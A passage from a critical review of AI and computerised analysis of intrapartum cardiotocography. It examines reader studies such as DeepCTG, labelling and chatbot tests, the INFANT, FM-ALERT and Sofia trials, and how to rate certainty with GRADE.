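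Participants could stop whenever they liked. Half of them read 19 tracings or fewer, and more than a quarter read all 100. Together they made 8,219 assessments.

| | Without AI (2,663 readings) | With AI (5,556 readings) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 54.0% (52.0–55.9) | 61.4% (60.1–62.7) |
| Sensitivity | 49.3% (46.5–52.0) | 61.7% (59.8–63.7) |
| Specificity | 58.7% (56.0–61.4) | 61.2% (59.4–63.0) |

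The small rise in specificity could easily be due to chance (P = 0.14), but the other two gains are statistically significant. Accuracy improved in all three professions and among both junior and senior clinicians. Because the tracings that came with AI help were chosen at random, the help is the most likely cause of the improvement.

The 95% intervals in the table are too narrow if the results are meant to apply to other tracings. They were calculated as if the 8,219 readings were independent, but the readings came from only 100 births, each read about 82 times. With a different 100 births, the gain could be noticeably larger or smaller.

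The benefit also looks smaller when compared with the 58% that unaided clinicians achieved on the same website in the 2024 experiment by Ben M'Barek and colleagues. The randomised comparison is more reliable, because that experiment had different readers. But people who get help with most tracings may try less hard on the rest, which would exaggerate the benefit.

The study had no funding. Two of the three researchers who did the statistical analysis are employees of Genos Care and hold shares in it.

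### The model behind the advice

The program, DeepCTG 1.0, uses logistic regression, one of the simplest ways to learn from past births. It measures four things in the last 30 minutes of the tracing: the lowest and highest values of the baseline, and the total areas of the accelerations and decelerations, which reflect their size and length. The model multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a risk:

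z = b₀ + b₁ × lowest baseline + b₂ × highest baseline + b₃ × acceleration area + b₄ × deceleration area

risk = e^z / (1 + e^z)

Participants saw the baseline, accelerations and decelerations marked on the tracing. They also saw the risk as a percentage and a label (low below 30%, high above 80%, moderate in between), and how much each measurement contributed to it.

The developers began with 25 measurements. *DeepCTG® 1.0* reports that the AUC on births held back from training was 0.750 with all 25 and 0.757 with only these four. The area of decelerations was the best single predictor, with an AUC of 0.675. When the developers tested each measurement alone, a larger area of accelerations also went with a higher risk. Guidelines treat accelerations as a good sign, so the on-screen explanation could contradict what clinicians have learned.

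### How clinicians used the advice

Clinicians disagreed with the model in 41.0% of readings without its help and in 31.6% with it. (The paper prints these two figures in the reverse order, but only this order fits its overall rate of 34.6%.) The model was right in about two thirds of the disagreements, which implies that it was right in about 71% of all readings. Aided clinicians would have scored about ten percentage points higher if they had always followed the model. The difference between aided clinicians and the model alone was significant except for babies with a pH below 7.05.

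The published percentages also show what happened when the advice was good and when it was bad:

| | Clinicians correct without AI | Clinicians correct with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 59% | 71% |
| Model wrong | 42% | 38% |

The model's good advice helped clinicians more than its bad advice hurt them, and it gave good advice more often than bad. A less accurate model could do net harm if clinicians trusted it as much.

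Ben M'Barek and colleagues cite studies suggesting that doctors undervalue AI advice or stick to their first impression. They also cite Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. The Ben M'Barek experiment may have encouraged such avoidance, because participants learned after each case whether they had been right. With only two possible answers, they could then work out whether the model had been right, and would have seen it give the wrong answer about three times in ten.

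Overruling a model can be sensible when the clinician has information that the model was not given, such as that the mother has a fever. Participants in this study had almost no such information, so overruling the model usually made their readings less accurate. On a ward, clinicians might have better reasons to disagree with it.

AI help can make a much bigger difference in other areas of pregnancy care. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, it raised the AUC of 13 readers from 0.689 to 0.909 for eight kinds of abnormal finding. One likely reason is that readers can check the ultrasound image to see whether an abnormality flagged by the AI is real, whereas they cannot check a predicted pH by looking at the tracing.

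### Did the clinicians agree more?

With the program's help, agreement (kappa) rose by 0.18 between professions, 0.23 between experience levels and 0.31 between countries. The standard deviation of individual success rates fell from 12.0 to 8.2 percentage points.

Part of this improvement comes from the design, because each participant read about twice as many tracings with help as without it, and a success rate based on more readings varies less by chance. If chance were the only source of the spread, doubling the readings would reduce it from 12.0 to about 8.5 even if the help had no effect.

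The kappas have a similar problem because they compare the majority answers of whole groups. British participants, for example, gave about nine readings per tracing with the AI's help but only four without, and a majority of nine is more stable than a majority of four. The advice probably increased agreement among clinicians, since it showed them all the same risk for each tracing, but by less than the reported figures suggest.

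### From the website to the ward

Half the babies in the experiment had acidaemia, and the program's risk estimates suited that mix because its developers had given affected and unaffected babies equal total weight in training. Acidaemia is much rarer on an ordinary ward, so a displayed risk of 80% would be far too high there. Clinicians using the program also flagged 39% of the unaffected babies, so most of their alarms on an ordinary ward would be false.

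The researchers left out caesareans, in which the recording may stop well before the birth, so the sample lacks many of the births that worried staff most. Participants also saw only the end of labour, and they knew the baby's actual birth weight, which staff can only estimate before delivery.

Participants also received immediate feedback, whereas staff on a ward learn the pH only after the birth. This feedback could teach participants how common acidaemia was in the sample and how far to trust the program.

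The developers had already validated the model on the Czech collection, and the 2026 paper does not state whether the version used in the study had also been trained on those births. If it had, its advice was probably better than it would be elsewhere, but the difference should be small because a model that uses four measurements cannot overfit much. Its AUC was 0.780 on training births and 0.757 on births held back from training. When the developers trained it only on other data sets, its AUC on the Czech births was 0.743. A bigger limitation is that all 100 tracings came from one hospital.

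Ben M'Barek and colleagues showed that a simple model can help clinicians sort stored tracings, which is a good reason to run the prospective studies they call for. They also suggest that the program could help clinicians detect acidaemia without increasing unnecessary interventions, because specificity did not fall. The study could not test the effect on interventions, because participants only predicted a pH and never chose a treatment.

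### An earlier study with a larger gain

In *Access to computerised analysis of intrapartum cardiotocographs improves clinicians’ prediction*, Costa, Santos and colleagues (2010) had three experienced clinicians read 204 tracings and estimate the exact pH. They reported that the share of estimates within 0.10 of the true value rose from 46% to 70% with the rule-based system SisPorto.

This measure is very different from accuracy in deciding whether a pH is below 7.15. Most babies have similar pH values, so a clinician who guessed an ordinary value every time could do well on it without identifying any sick babies. The 24-point gain is therefore not comparable with the 7-point gain in the 2026 study.

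Costa and colleagues also randomised the tracings rather than the readers, with 104 shown with SisPorto's analysis and 100 without. The two sets came from different babies, so part of the gain could be due to easier tracings in the first set. In the 2026 study, some participants saw a tracing with help and others saw the same tracing without it, which largely removes this problem. Ayres-de-Campos, one of Costa's co-authors, had helped to develop SisPorto.

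Better prediction also does not guarantee better outcomes for babies. INFANT, a later trial of a different rule-based system, found no reduction in poor outcomes.

### When the humans did better

Miyata, Shibata and colleagues (2025), in *Cardiotocography-Based Experimental Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Judgment*, compared people and AI on 489 births at Fukuoka University Hospital in Japan. In 31 of these births the baby was affected, meaning its pH was below 7.1 or its Apgar score was below 6 at one or five minutes. The 34 obstetricians and 22 midwives were each asked to judge 50 tracings without help.

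| | Affected babies found (of 31) | False alarms (of 458) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 7 | 37 | 0.693 |
| Deep network | 7 | 83 | 0.524 |
| Random forest using 44 measured features | 1 | 28 | 0.514 |

Neither AI system did significantly better than chance. With only 31 affected babies, each AUC could be off by about 0.1, so the size of the clinicians' lead is uncertain. The comparison also slightly favoured the clinicians, because their score for each tracing combined the answers of about four people.

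The deep network's result suggests that internal tests can overstate accuracy. In the developers' earlier cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest, the AI had an AUC of 0.949. It is apparently the same system whose AUC of 0.95 on 38,073 recordings is among the highest published for this task. On later births, it performed close to chance, and Miyata and colleagues write that the difference remains unexplained.

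They nevertheless conclude that AI can complement human judgement, because multiplying the clinicians' and the network's scores raised specificity from 92% to 98%. But the combined score identified only three of the 31 affected babies, while the clinicians alone identified seven. The scores were also combined afterwards, without any clinician seeing the AI's answer, so the study does not show how clinicians would have used it.

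### A test of labels

GE HealthCare, which makes fetal monitors, has tested an algorithm that marks features on the tracing (*Non‐inferiority analysis of a fetal heart rate artificial intelligence algorithm*, Pardasani, Vitullo and colleagues, 2026). All six authors work for GE HealthCare or for another company, Boston Strategic Partners.

The algorithm labelled 800 half-hour tracings from five American hospitals, and ten experienced nurses each labelled 80 of them. Panels of specially certified nurses then accepted or rejected each label without knowing whether it came from a nurse or the algorithm. The algorithm counted as non-inferior on a feature if the 95% interval ruled out an acceptance rate 15 or more percentage points below the nurses'.

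| Feature | Nurses' labels accepted | Algorithm's labels accepted | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 69.3% | 65.9% | 3.4 (−1.5 to 8.3) |
| Accelerations | 92.9% | 89.9% | 3.0 (0.7 to 5.3) |
| Decelerations | 80.6% | 73.5% | 7.1 (3.7 to 10.6) |
| Type of deceleration | 74.0% | 64.9% | 9.1 (5.4 to 12.9) |
| Variability | 91.4% | 93.1% | −1.8 (−4.1 to 0.6) |
| Contraction frequency | 43.0% | 34.8% | 8.3 (3.6 to 12.9) |
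| Contraction duration | 44.0% | 21.9% | 22.1 (17.4 to 26.9) |

The algorithm missed the margin for contraction duration. The researchers then allowed a 20-second difference between the two labels, which reduced the gap to 13.8 points, but the upper end of the interval (17.6) was still above the 15-point margin. A conference abstract by Pardasani, Becker and colleagues (2026) nevertheless describes the results as comparable for all endpoints.

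The nurses did better than the algorithm at recognising accelerations, decelerations, type of deceleration and contraction frequency. For each of these, the whole interval is above zero, so the difference is statistically significant, but it is small enough to fall within the margin for calling the algorithm "non-inferior". The algorithm recognised 74% of the tracings with decelerations and the nurses recognised 91%, a difference that matters because decelerations are among the main warning signs.

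An earlier paper, *Development of a novel artificial intelligence algorithm for interpreting fetal heart rate* (Pardasani, Vitullo and colleagues, 2025), found the same weakness. The algorithm detected only 46% of individual decelerations, even though the test used only tracings whose labels two independent reviewers had accepted.

### Why agreement does not make either side right

GE's study has no information on the babies' outcomes. Nurses labelled the training data, and other nurses trained in the same definitions judged the results, so the algorithm could repeat the nurses' mistakes and still score well. The pooled kappa of 0.49 between programs and experts has the same limitation.

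In the 2026 website experiment, unaided clinicians and the model gave the same answer in 59% of readings, although neither had seen the other's answer. The published figures imply that about 30% of these shared answers were wrong.

Experts can also label the same tracing differently once they know the baby's outcome. In *Knowledge of adverse neonatal outcome alters clinicians’ interpretation of the intrapartum cardiotocograph* (Ayres‐de‐Campos, Arteiro and colleagues, 2011), five obstetricians classified 40 tracings, then classified them again two months later in a different order, this time knowing each baby's pH. When the pH was below 7.05, they called significantly more tracings pathological than they had the first time. A model trained on the second set of labels would learn partly from information that nobody has during labour.

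### General-purpose language models

Karmakar, Spessot and colleagues tested GPT-4V, a chatbot not built for reading tracings, on tracings from 1,000 labours. Its ratings alone had an AUC of 0.55 to 0.58, little better than chance. When the ratings were combined with clinical information, the AUC was 0.71 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.78), compared with 0.61 for clinicians' judgement.

Much of that improvement may come from the clinical information. Clinical information alone predicted whether clinicians would intervene about as well as it did with GPT-4V added. Newer models have also replaced GPT-4V, so these results do not show what current models can do.

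Psilopatis, Monod and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative evaluation of publicly available large language models*, tested four chatbots against experts' categories. Of 30 normal tracings, Microsoft's Copilot got 29 right, ChatGPT-4.0 got 14 and Gemini 2.0 got two, while DeepSeek could not read the images. They then gave ChatGPT and Copilot 30 abnormal tracings, of which ChatGPT recognised 15 and Copilot none. Copilot had described nearly every tracing as reassuring, so its 97% score in the first round was not evidence that it could tell normal from abnormal.

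Systems adapted to the task have done better, but these results don't measure outcomes in labour. Sun and Hu (2025), in *CTG-Insight*, assigned a separate language-model agent to each of five features and had another agent combine their findings. They report 96.4% accuracy on a public data set, but the system is meant to explain remote monitoring to expectant parents. *Large language models surpass domain-specific architectures for antepartum electronic fetal monitoring analysis* (2025) reports that language models outperformed specialised networks, but on recordings made before labour.

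A non-exhaustive search in December 2026 found no test of ChatGPT-5 or any later general-purpose model on tracings from labour. The closest evidence is *Performance of Vision-Enabled Large Language Models in Image-Based Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, in which Soubh and colleagues gave 70 electrocardiogram images to six general-purpose models. ChatGPT-5 was the most accurate but did not match experts. Newer models may do better, and researchers could find out quickly by testing them on labour recordings that have known cord pH values and were not in the models' training data.

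## Has computer interpretation improved outcomes for mothers and babies?

In the two largest randomised trials of computerised CTG in labour, babies did no better when staff had the software than when staff read the tracing alone. A much smaller Bulgarian trial had more favourable results. All three trials tested programs that score familiar features of the tracing, so they do not show whether newer machine-learning systems would help.

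### The INFANT trial

Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues (2017), in *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)*, recruited 47,062 women in 24 maternity units in the UK and Ireland between January 2010 and August 2013. The women were at least 35 weeks pregnant with one baby or twins, and staff had already decided that they needed continuous monitoring. British guidance is to offer low-risk women intermittent listening instead, so the participants were at higher risk than the average woman in labour.

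All 24 units already used Guardian, a system made by K2 Medical Systems that shows the tracing on screens at the bedside and elsewhere on the ward. A computer randomly assigned half the women to have the INFANT software running as well. The software assessed the signal quality, baseline, variability, accelerations, decelerations and contractions, and issued a blue, yellow or red alert if the overall pattern was abnormal. It did not advise staff on what to do. Because both groups had Guardian, the trial measured the effect of adding the analysis and alerts, not of replacing paper with screens.

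The main outcome included babies who died during labour or within 28 days of birth (unless the cause was a congenital abnormality) and babies who needed cooling treatment for encephalopathy. It also included babies who showed signs of compromise at birth and spent at least 48 hours in a neonatal unit with feeding difficulties, breathing problems or encephalopathy.

| Outcome | With software (23,263 babies) | Without software (23,351 babies) | Adjusted relative risk (95% interval) |
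|---|---|---|---|
| Any poor outcome | 172 (0.7%) | 171 (0.7%) | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Stillbirth during labour | 1 | 2 | 0.50 (0.05–5.53) |
| Death within 28 days | 6 | 4 | 1.51 (0.42–5.33) |
| Encephalopathy needing cooling | 18 | 21 | 0.86 (0.46–1.61) |
| Admission with signs of compromise | 147 | 144 | 1.02 (0.81–1.29) |

Admissions make up 85% of the poor outcomes, so the combined result mostly reflects them. Staff knew which women had the software, and this could have affected their decisions to admit babies. To limit this problem, neonatologists who did not know which group each baby was in reviewed the admissions and decided which ones met the definition.

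The software did not reduce operative births either. Caesareans accounted for 24.4% of births with the software and 23.8% without it, and instrumental births accounted for 24.5% with it and 24.7% without it. Severe acidaemia was equally common in both groups, although about 38% of the babies had no recorded cord pH.

Apgar scores came close to showing a benefit for the babies. Five minutes after birth, 43 babies in the software group and 65 in the comparison group scored below 4, a relative risk of 0.67 (99% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.11). A 95% interval would have narrowly excluded 1, but Brocklehurst and colleagues had chosen the stricter level for secondary outcomes because they were testing so many. There was no matching fall in encephalopathy or admissions, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

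Staff took blood samples from babies' scalps in 10.3% of labours with the software and 9.5% without it (relative risk 1.08, 99% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.16). For every 124 women monitored with the software, about one more had this invasive test, with no measurable gain for the babies.

### The children at age two

The trial's second main outcome was the children's development at two years. Parents returned 7,066 questionnaires, of which 6,707 were complete enough to score. The average score was 98.0 in the software group and 97.2 in the comparison group. The adjusted difference was 0.63 points (95% interval −0.98 to 2.25), which is very small compared with the standard deviation of about 33 points. Four children in each group had cerebral palsy, and about 6% of the children assessed for disability in each group had a major disability. The trial also found no evidence of a difference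 in the use of health services or in total costs.

These results are reassuring about harm but are weaker evidence on whether the software prevented brain injury. Brocklehurst and colleagues drew the follow-up sample from surviving children who had not had a poor outcome at birth, which left out the children in whom a difference was most likely to appear. The mothers who replied were also more likely than the rest to be white and to be having their first baby.

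### FM-ALERT and the trial in Sofia

The second large trial, FM-ALERT, tested SisPorto in five British hospitals. The trial, reported in *Central fetal monitoring with and without computer analysis* (Nunes, Ayres-de-Campos and colleagues, 2017), assigned 3,961 women to computer analysis with real-time alerts and 3,769 to ordinary visual reading. In both groups, staff could take fetal scalp blood samples and use ST analysis, which checks the fetal electrocardiogram for signs of oxygen shortage.

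Metabolic acidosis occurred in 16 babies (0.40%) with the software and 22 (0.58%) without it, a relative risk of 0.69 (95% interval 0.36 to 1.31). Rates of operative birth, blood sampling, low Apgar scores, HIE and death did not differ significantly either. The trial team included Ayres-de-Campos, one of SisPorto's developers. However, the team published its plan, *A randomised clinical trial of intrapartum fetal monitoring with computer analysis* (Ayres-de-Campos, Ugwumadu and colleagues, 2010), before recruitment began, which makes it harder to change the main outcome after seeing the results.

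FM-ALERT was too small to show whether the software reduces metabolic acidosis. Nunes and colleagues had expected the software to cut the rate from 2.8% to 1.8%, but the rate without it was only 0.58%, about a fifth of what they had planned for. They would have needed roughly 35,000 women, instead of 7,730, to have an 80% chance of detecting the same proportional reduction from that lower rate. The result is compatible with either a substantial benefit or a modest harm.

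In the third trial, Ignatov and Lutomski tested the program that adds up scores for three features. They ran it at a maternity hospital in Sofia, with 360 women in each group. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that every outcome was less common with the software, including caesareans and forceps births. Campanile and colleagues list 5 cases of acidosis with the software and 16 without it, which gives a relative risk of 0.31, with a confidence interval from about 0.12 to 0.84.

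That would be a striking benefit, but there are reasons for caution. The trial's entry in a public trial registry, ISRCTN's *A randomised trial to determine whether CTG monitoring with a computerised decision* (2014), dates from more than three years after recruitment ended in March 2011, so readers cannot use it to check whether the researchers chose their outcomes before they saw the data. The entry lists four primary outcomes, which makes it more likely that at least one would look favourable by chance.

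The entry also describes the comparison group as having ordinary CTG, with scalp blood sampling if necessary, but lists no sampling for the software group. If only the comparison group had access to sampling, the trial compared two ways of managing labour that differed in more than the software.

Acidosis occurred in 4.4% of the comparison group, a far higher rate than in the British trials. The definition may explain part of the gap, because the registry entry specifies a pH below 7.05 without requiring a high base deficit. But INFANT recorded a pH that low in 1.9% of the babies with a measurement, so the definition probably doesn't explain all of it. The women in Sofia may have been at higher risk, or staff may have acted later. Either way, a benefit in Sofia might not carry over to hospitals where acidosis is rarer.

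### Comparing the software with a stethoscope

No trial in the network meta-analysis by Al Wattar and colleagues compared computerised CTG directly with listening to the heartbeat at intervals. The analysis, which included 33 trials and 118,863 women, compared the two indirectly through ordinary CTG with scalp blood sampling. INFANT and FM-ALERT compared computerised CTG with ordinary CTG, and older trials compared ordinary CTG with listening at intervals.

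The estimated 21% higher risk of emergency caesarean with computerised CTG and blood sampling comes from this indirect comparison. By the same method, women monitored this way were 80% more likely to have an emergency caesarean for suspected fetal distress than women whose midwives listened intermittently (interval 6% to 207%), and about two and a half times as likely to have an instrumental birth for that reason.

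An indirect comparison is fair only if the trials it links involved similar women and similar care. The trials that directly compared listening with CTG and blood sampling date from 1976 to 1994, when hospitals performed far fewer caesareans. Some also recruited low-risk women, whereas everyone in INFANT had a reason for continuous monitoring. The 21% is therefore only a rough guide for a hospital choosing between the two methods today.

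The network's estimates for emergency caesareans are also hard to reconcile with INFANT. Emergency caesareans were 0.71 times as common with listening as with ordinary CTG and blood sampling. Multiplying 1.21 by 0.71 gives 0.86, which implies that adding the software to ordinary CTG reduced emergency caesareans by about 14%. In the network ranking, where 100 is best at avoiding these operations, computerised CTG with sampling also did better than ordinary CTG with sampling, scoring 53 against 8.

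INFANT measured that comparison directly in 46,000 women, and caesareans were slightly more common with the software. Its counts rule out a reduction of more than about 0.2 percentage points, while a 14% reduction would be more than three points. This direct result deserves more trust than the ranking, which is not good evidence that the software prevents caesareans.

Al Wattar and colleagues left the Sofia trial out of their main analysis because no other trial tested computerised CTG without blood sampling. When they included it in another analysis, the software roughly halved emergency caesareans compared with every other method. They advise caution because this result depends on one small trial with a potentially high risk of bias.

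### Were the alerts accurate enough?

INFANT's alerts were often wrong. One of the investigators, an obstetrician, examined the last red alert, the most serious kind, in 473 readable tracings and judged 58% of these alerts valid. In 27%, the monitor had apparently picked up the mother's heart rate instead of the baby's. In 8%, the software had misread accelerations, and the remaining 7% had other causes. The exact shares are uncertain because they rest on one expert's opinion.

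Valid alerts can also be too common to be useful. At least one alert occurred for 97.5% of the women, and 74% had a yellow one, though fewer than 1% of babies had a poor outcome. Red alerts occurred in only 11% of labours. Even if all 172 babies with poor outcomes in the software group had triggered a red alert, about 93% of the labours with red alerts would have ended without a poor outcome.

O'Sullivan and colleagues nevertheless describe the software as effective at detecting abnormal heart rates. Both views could be right if the software found most abnormal patterns but also flagged many normal ones. A program can also correctly identify an abnormal pattern in a baby who is coping well. Brocklehurst and colleagues note that the alerts did not account for how long labour had lasted, how quickly it was progressing or whether there was meconium (the baby's first stool) in the waters, all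 of which might change how a clinician interprets the pattern.

### Did staff act on them?

Staff in INFANT were trained to use the software but had no extra training in responding to an abnormal tracing. The median time from the last red alert to the birth was 58 minutes in both groups. The researchers identified the comparison group's alerts afterwards by running the software on the stored tracings. The alerts therefore do not seem to have sped up births, although staff had good reason not to hurry when the monitor was recording the mother's pulse instead of the baby's heart rate.

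Staff did respond to the software to some extent. They took more blood samples and saw fewer yellow alerts per hour, 0.35 compared with 0.40 in the other group. Brocklehurst and colleagues suggest that staff may have responded to early alerts by reducing oxytocin, a drug that strengthens contractions, but they have no direct evidence for this. Whatever staff did differently did not change the babies' outcomes.

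A panel of senior clinicians also reviewed the care of 71 babies with an adverse outcome and metabolic acidosis. It judged that better care might have prevented the harm in 14 of 35 cases with the software and 13 of 36 without it. Brocklehurst and colleagues write that in most of these failures, staff seemed to have recognised the abnormality but not made the right decision. Software that only points out abnormalities would not correct those decisions.

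This is the most direct evidence for the explanation, but it comes from few cases. With groups of 35 and 36, the software could have raised or lowered the share of preventable cases by 20 percentage points without a statistically significant difference. The panel also knew that the babies had done badly, which may have influenced its verdicts.

Other evidence suggests a larger role for failures of recognition. O'Sullivan and colleagues cite reviews by NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England. Errors in interpreting the heart rate were the most common theme in those reviews, though the way the ward worked often contributed to them. Negligence claims are also not a representative sample of births. Staff may fail at both steps, and the balance may differ between hospitals.

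### Did staff already know what the software told them?

Programs that follow the same rules as midwives and doctors may have little to add. Balayla and Shrem, quoted by O'Sullivan and colleagues, likened such a program to a "second evaluator with similar instructions". They also reported a pooled kappa of 0.49, which complicates this explanation because it means programs and experts often disagreed. A warning can still be redundant in the cases that matter most if severe patterns are obvious to everyone.

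The same staff also cared for women in both groups. They could have learned from the software and read tracings better without it, which would have improved outcomes in the comparison group and hidden a benefit. *Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance* calls INFANT's results questionable for this reason. It also raises the possibility of a Hawthorne effect, in which people work more carefully because they know researchers are observing them.

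Brocklehurst and colleagues had foreseen that clinicians might learn from the software and then read the comparison group's tracings better too. They reasoned that some clinicians are poor at recognising patterns and would not improve by watching the software, so a benefit should still have appeared among those clinicians' patients. That assumption is plausible but untested. Researchers could look for learning by checking whether outcomes in the comparison group improved during the trial, or avoid the problem by randomising whole hospitals instead of individual women.

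### Were the outcomes too rare?

INFANT was large enough to rule out a halving of the combined outcome, the effect it was designed to detect. The trial was planned around an expected rate of about 3 poor outcomes per 1,000 births. The actual rate was about 7 per 1,000, which made the estimate more precise than planned, and the confidence interval excludes a reduction of more than 18%.

Even a trial of 46,000 births was too small to show whether the software prevents severe injuries to babies. Only 39 babies in the trial had encephalopathy that needed cooling, and the confidence interval for the software's effect ran from a 54% reduction to a 61% increase. If the software prevented a quarter of these cases, a trial would need nearly half a million births to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

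### Does the tracing contain enough information?

The value of the tracing limits what any software can achieve. *Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)*, a Cochrane review by Alfirevic and colleagues, compared continuous CTG with listening to the baby's heartbeat at intervals. Continuous CTG halved the rate of seizures in newborns (relative risk 0.50, confidence interval 0.31 to 0.80), so the tracing seems to carry some information that staff can use. But it did not significantly change the rate of cerebral palsy (relative risk 1.75, confidence interval 0.84 to 3.63), and it raised the rate of caesareans by 63%.

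In a commentary on INFANT, Frasch, Boylan and colleagues (2017) point out that the long-term consequences of those seizures are largely unknown. The benefit to the children is therefore uncertain even for the one outcome that improved.

Some of the missing information may be lost in the recording. Georgieva and colleagues describe monitors that use the fetal heart's electrical signal instead of ultrasound. These gave a reliable heart rate more than 95% of the time in labour, but only somewhat above 80% in the second stage. Better sensors could prevent many alerts caused by the mother's pulse without changing the algorithm.

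They would not solve the problem if the heart rate is only loosely related to injury. Georgieva and colleagues also argue that cord pH is a poor guide to how a baby will fare. A model that predicted pH perfectly might still miss some of the babies who need help and raise alarms about others who do not.

These explanations can all be partly true. The evidence is strongest that INFANT's alerts were often wrong or unhelpful and did not lead to faster births. Learning by staff is also a possible explanation, but it has not been tested. A shortage of births cannot explain the result for the combined outcome.

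### Would newer models do better?

INFANT, SisPorto and the Sofia program all rely on features that people chose, so their results do not show that a deep network would fail. O'Sullivan and colleagues argue that newer models could help by finding patterns that readers cannot see and by including clinical information. Ben M'Barek and colleagues report that critics have blamed INFANT's result on the trial's design, the model's performance and inadequate staff training.

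A better model could correct weak or redundant alerts, but it would still depend on staff making the right decision in time, and showing an effect on rare injuries would still require a very large trial. The older systems did not demonstrate a benefit that newer ones could be assumed to share. A hospital that adopts a deep network because it is more accurate than INFANT is relying on a link between accuracy and outcomes that has not been shown in the large trials.

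Studies of SisPorto show why the link between better interpretation and better outcomes needs testing. In an experiment by Costa and colleagues, three clinicians estimated cord pH more accurately with SisPorto's help, but FM-ALERT found no significant improvement in babies' outcomes with the same system. So far, the evidence for DeepCTG covers only interpretation.

### Observational studies and trials under way

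Some evidence from routine care is more favourable. *Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance* describes a 14-year Portuguese observational study that linked computer analysis to fewer cases of HIE and fewer caesareans. The long period makes the result relevant to everyday practice, but training, staffing and the treatment of high-risk pregnancies could also have changed in that time. Without a comparison group over the same years, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the software.

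A randomised trial registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, *FRI a Method of Reading Cardiotocography (CTG) in Labor* (2024), tests another approach, the Fetal Reserve Index, which is a scoring algorithm rather than a machine-learning model. The plan is to enrol women whose tracings are already worrying, then use the algorithm in one group and the hospital's usual protocol in the other. The outcomes include acidosis and Apgar scores. Restricting the trial to labours in which a decision is needed should make differences easier to detect than in a general sample, but the results would not apply to women whose tracings looked normal.

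Tome, Laurent and colleagues (2026) at the University of Oxford studied the usability of software for labour triage, the assessment of women at the start of labour, and developed it with its intended users (*Multicenter Usability Evaluation and Co-Development of a Digital Decision-Support Tool*). Experience with INFANT suggests that this work is worthwhile, because accurate advice is of little use if it does not fit the way staff make decisions. However, a usability study cannot show whether babies do better.

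## What should a review say about clinical use?

A review of accuracy studies shows how often programs were right about past births. Whether a hospital should use a program also depends on what staff do when it raises an alarm, whether their response helps the baby, and how many women have an unnecessary operation as a result.

### From accuracy to benefit

A program helps only if four conditions hold. It must be accurate in the women it is meant for, including those with poor recordings and those still hours from giving birth. Its alarms must change what staff decide. Those decisions must lead to a treatment that works better when given earlier. The benefit must outweigh the harm from extra interventions.

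A program can flag most of the babies who would develop HIE and still prevent few injuries. In an invented example, 150 babies in 100,000 labours would develop HIE. A program with a sensitivity of 60% flags 90 of them, but staff would have recognised 50 of those anyway. Staff respond in time to half of the other 40 alarms, and earlier treatment prevents the injury in half of those 20 babies. The program therefore prevents 10 of the 150 injuries, or 7%. At a specificity of 80%, it also raises about 20,000 false alarms. If one in 100 of these leads to an unnecessary caesarean, that is 200 operations, or 20 for every injury prevented.

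In this example, raising the sensitivity to 80% would prevent at most seven or eight more injuries. Getting staff to respond in time to all 40 new alarms would prevent ten more. A 7% reduction is far too small for the INFANT trial to have detected.

The treatments are a weak point, because guidelines disagree about what staff should do when a tracing looks worrying. Mercer and colleagues list extra intravenous fluid and amnioinfusion (running fluid into the uterus, for example to relieve pressure on the cord) among the first responses to a Category II tracing. NICE's *Fetal monitoring in labour* (2022) advises against amnioinfusion, and against intravenous fluid unless the woman has low blood pressure or signs of sepsis. Both guidelines support changing the mother's position and reducing oxytocin, and both advise against giving her oxygen for the baby's sake. In 16 trials that Mercer and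 colleagues cite, oxygen improved neither cord pH nor Apgar scores.

Scalp blood sampling, which could separate true alarms from false ones, is also in doubt. NICE makes no recommendation on it because the evidence is so limited, and its committee was concerned that sampling can delay a necessary birth. Ayres-de-Campos and colleagues, in FIGO's guidance on additional monitoring technologies, cite a median of 18 minutes between deciding to sample and getting the result.

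Trials of ST analysis, which adds information from the fetal electrocardiogram, show why a review should be cautious about generalising even from favourable trials. Mercer and colleagues describe a Swedish trial of 4,966 women in which ST analysis reduced both acidaemia and operative births. In a later American trial of 11,108 women, 0.9% of babies had a poor outcome with ST analysis and 0.7% without it (relative risk 1.31, interval 0.87 to 1.98). The American hospitals used a simpler classification of tracings and had no scalp blood sampling, which may explain part of the difference in results. ACOG now recommends against routine use of ST analysis.

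### Rating certainty with GRADE

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a widely used system for rating trust in a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from accuracy studies starts at high if researchers tested suitable patients against a sound reference standard. Reviewers then lower the rating by one or two levels for serious problems in any of five areas. They rate sensitivity and specificity separately.

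Suppose that reviewers pool 12 studies of models that flag babies with a cord pH below 7.05. Five of the studies use the Czech recordings. The invented results are:

| Measure | Pooled estimate | Confidence interval | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 64% to 83% | 31% to 95% |
| Specificity | 80% | 74% to 85% | 50% to 94% |

The reviewers want to know whether such models could warn staff during labour. They decided in advance that a useful model needs sensitivity and specificity of at least 70% each.

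| Area | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias (faults in the studies' design) | Down one level | Several studies left out poor recordings or chose the alarm threshold on the test births |
| Indirectness (a mismatch between the studies and the question) | Down one level | Every study used the end of a stored recording, but staff need warnings earlier |
| Inconsistency (unexplained differences between results) | Down one level | The prediction intervals range from poor to excellent, and different thresholds explain only part of this |
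| Imprecision (too little data) | Down one level for sensitivity only | The confidence interval for sensitivity includes values below 70%, and counting the Czech births five times makes it too narrow |
| Publication bias (missing results) | No change | Unpublished failures are plausible, but the reviewers have no direct evidence of them |

Three downgrades lower the certainty of both figures from high to very low, which means the true accuracy is likely to differ substantially from the pooled estimate. The fourth downgrade for sensitivity has no effect, because very low is the lowest rating.

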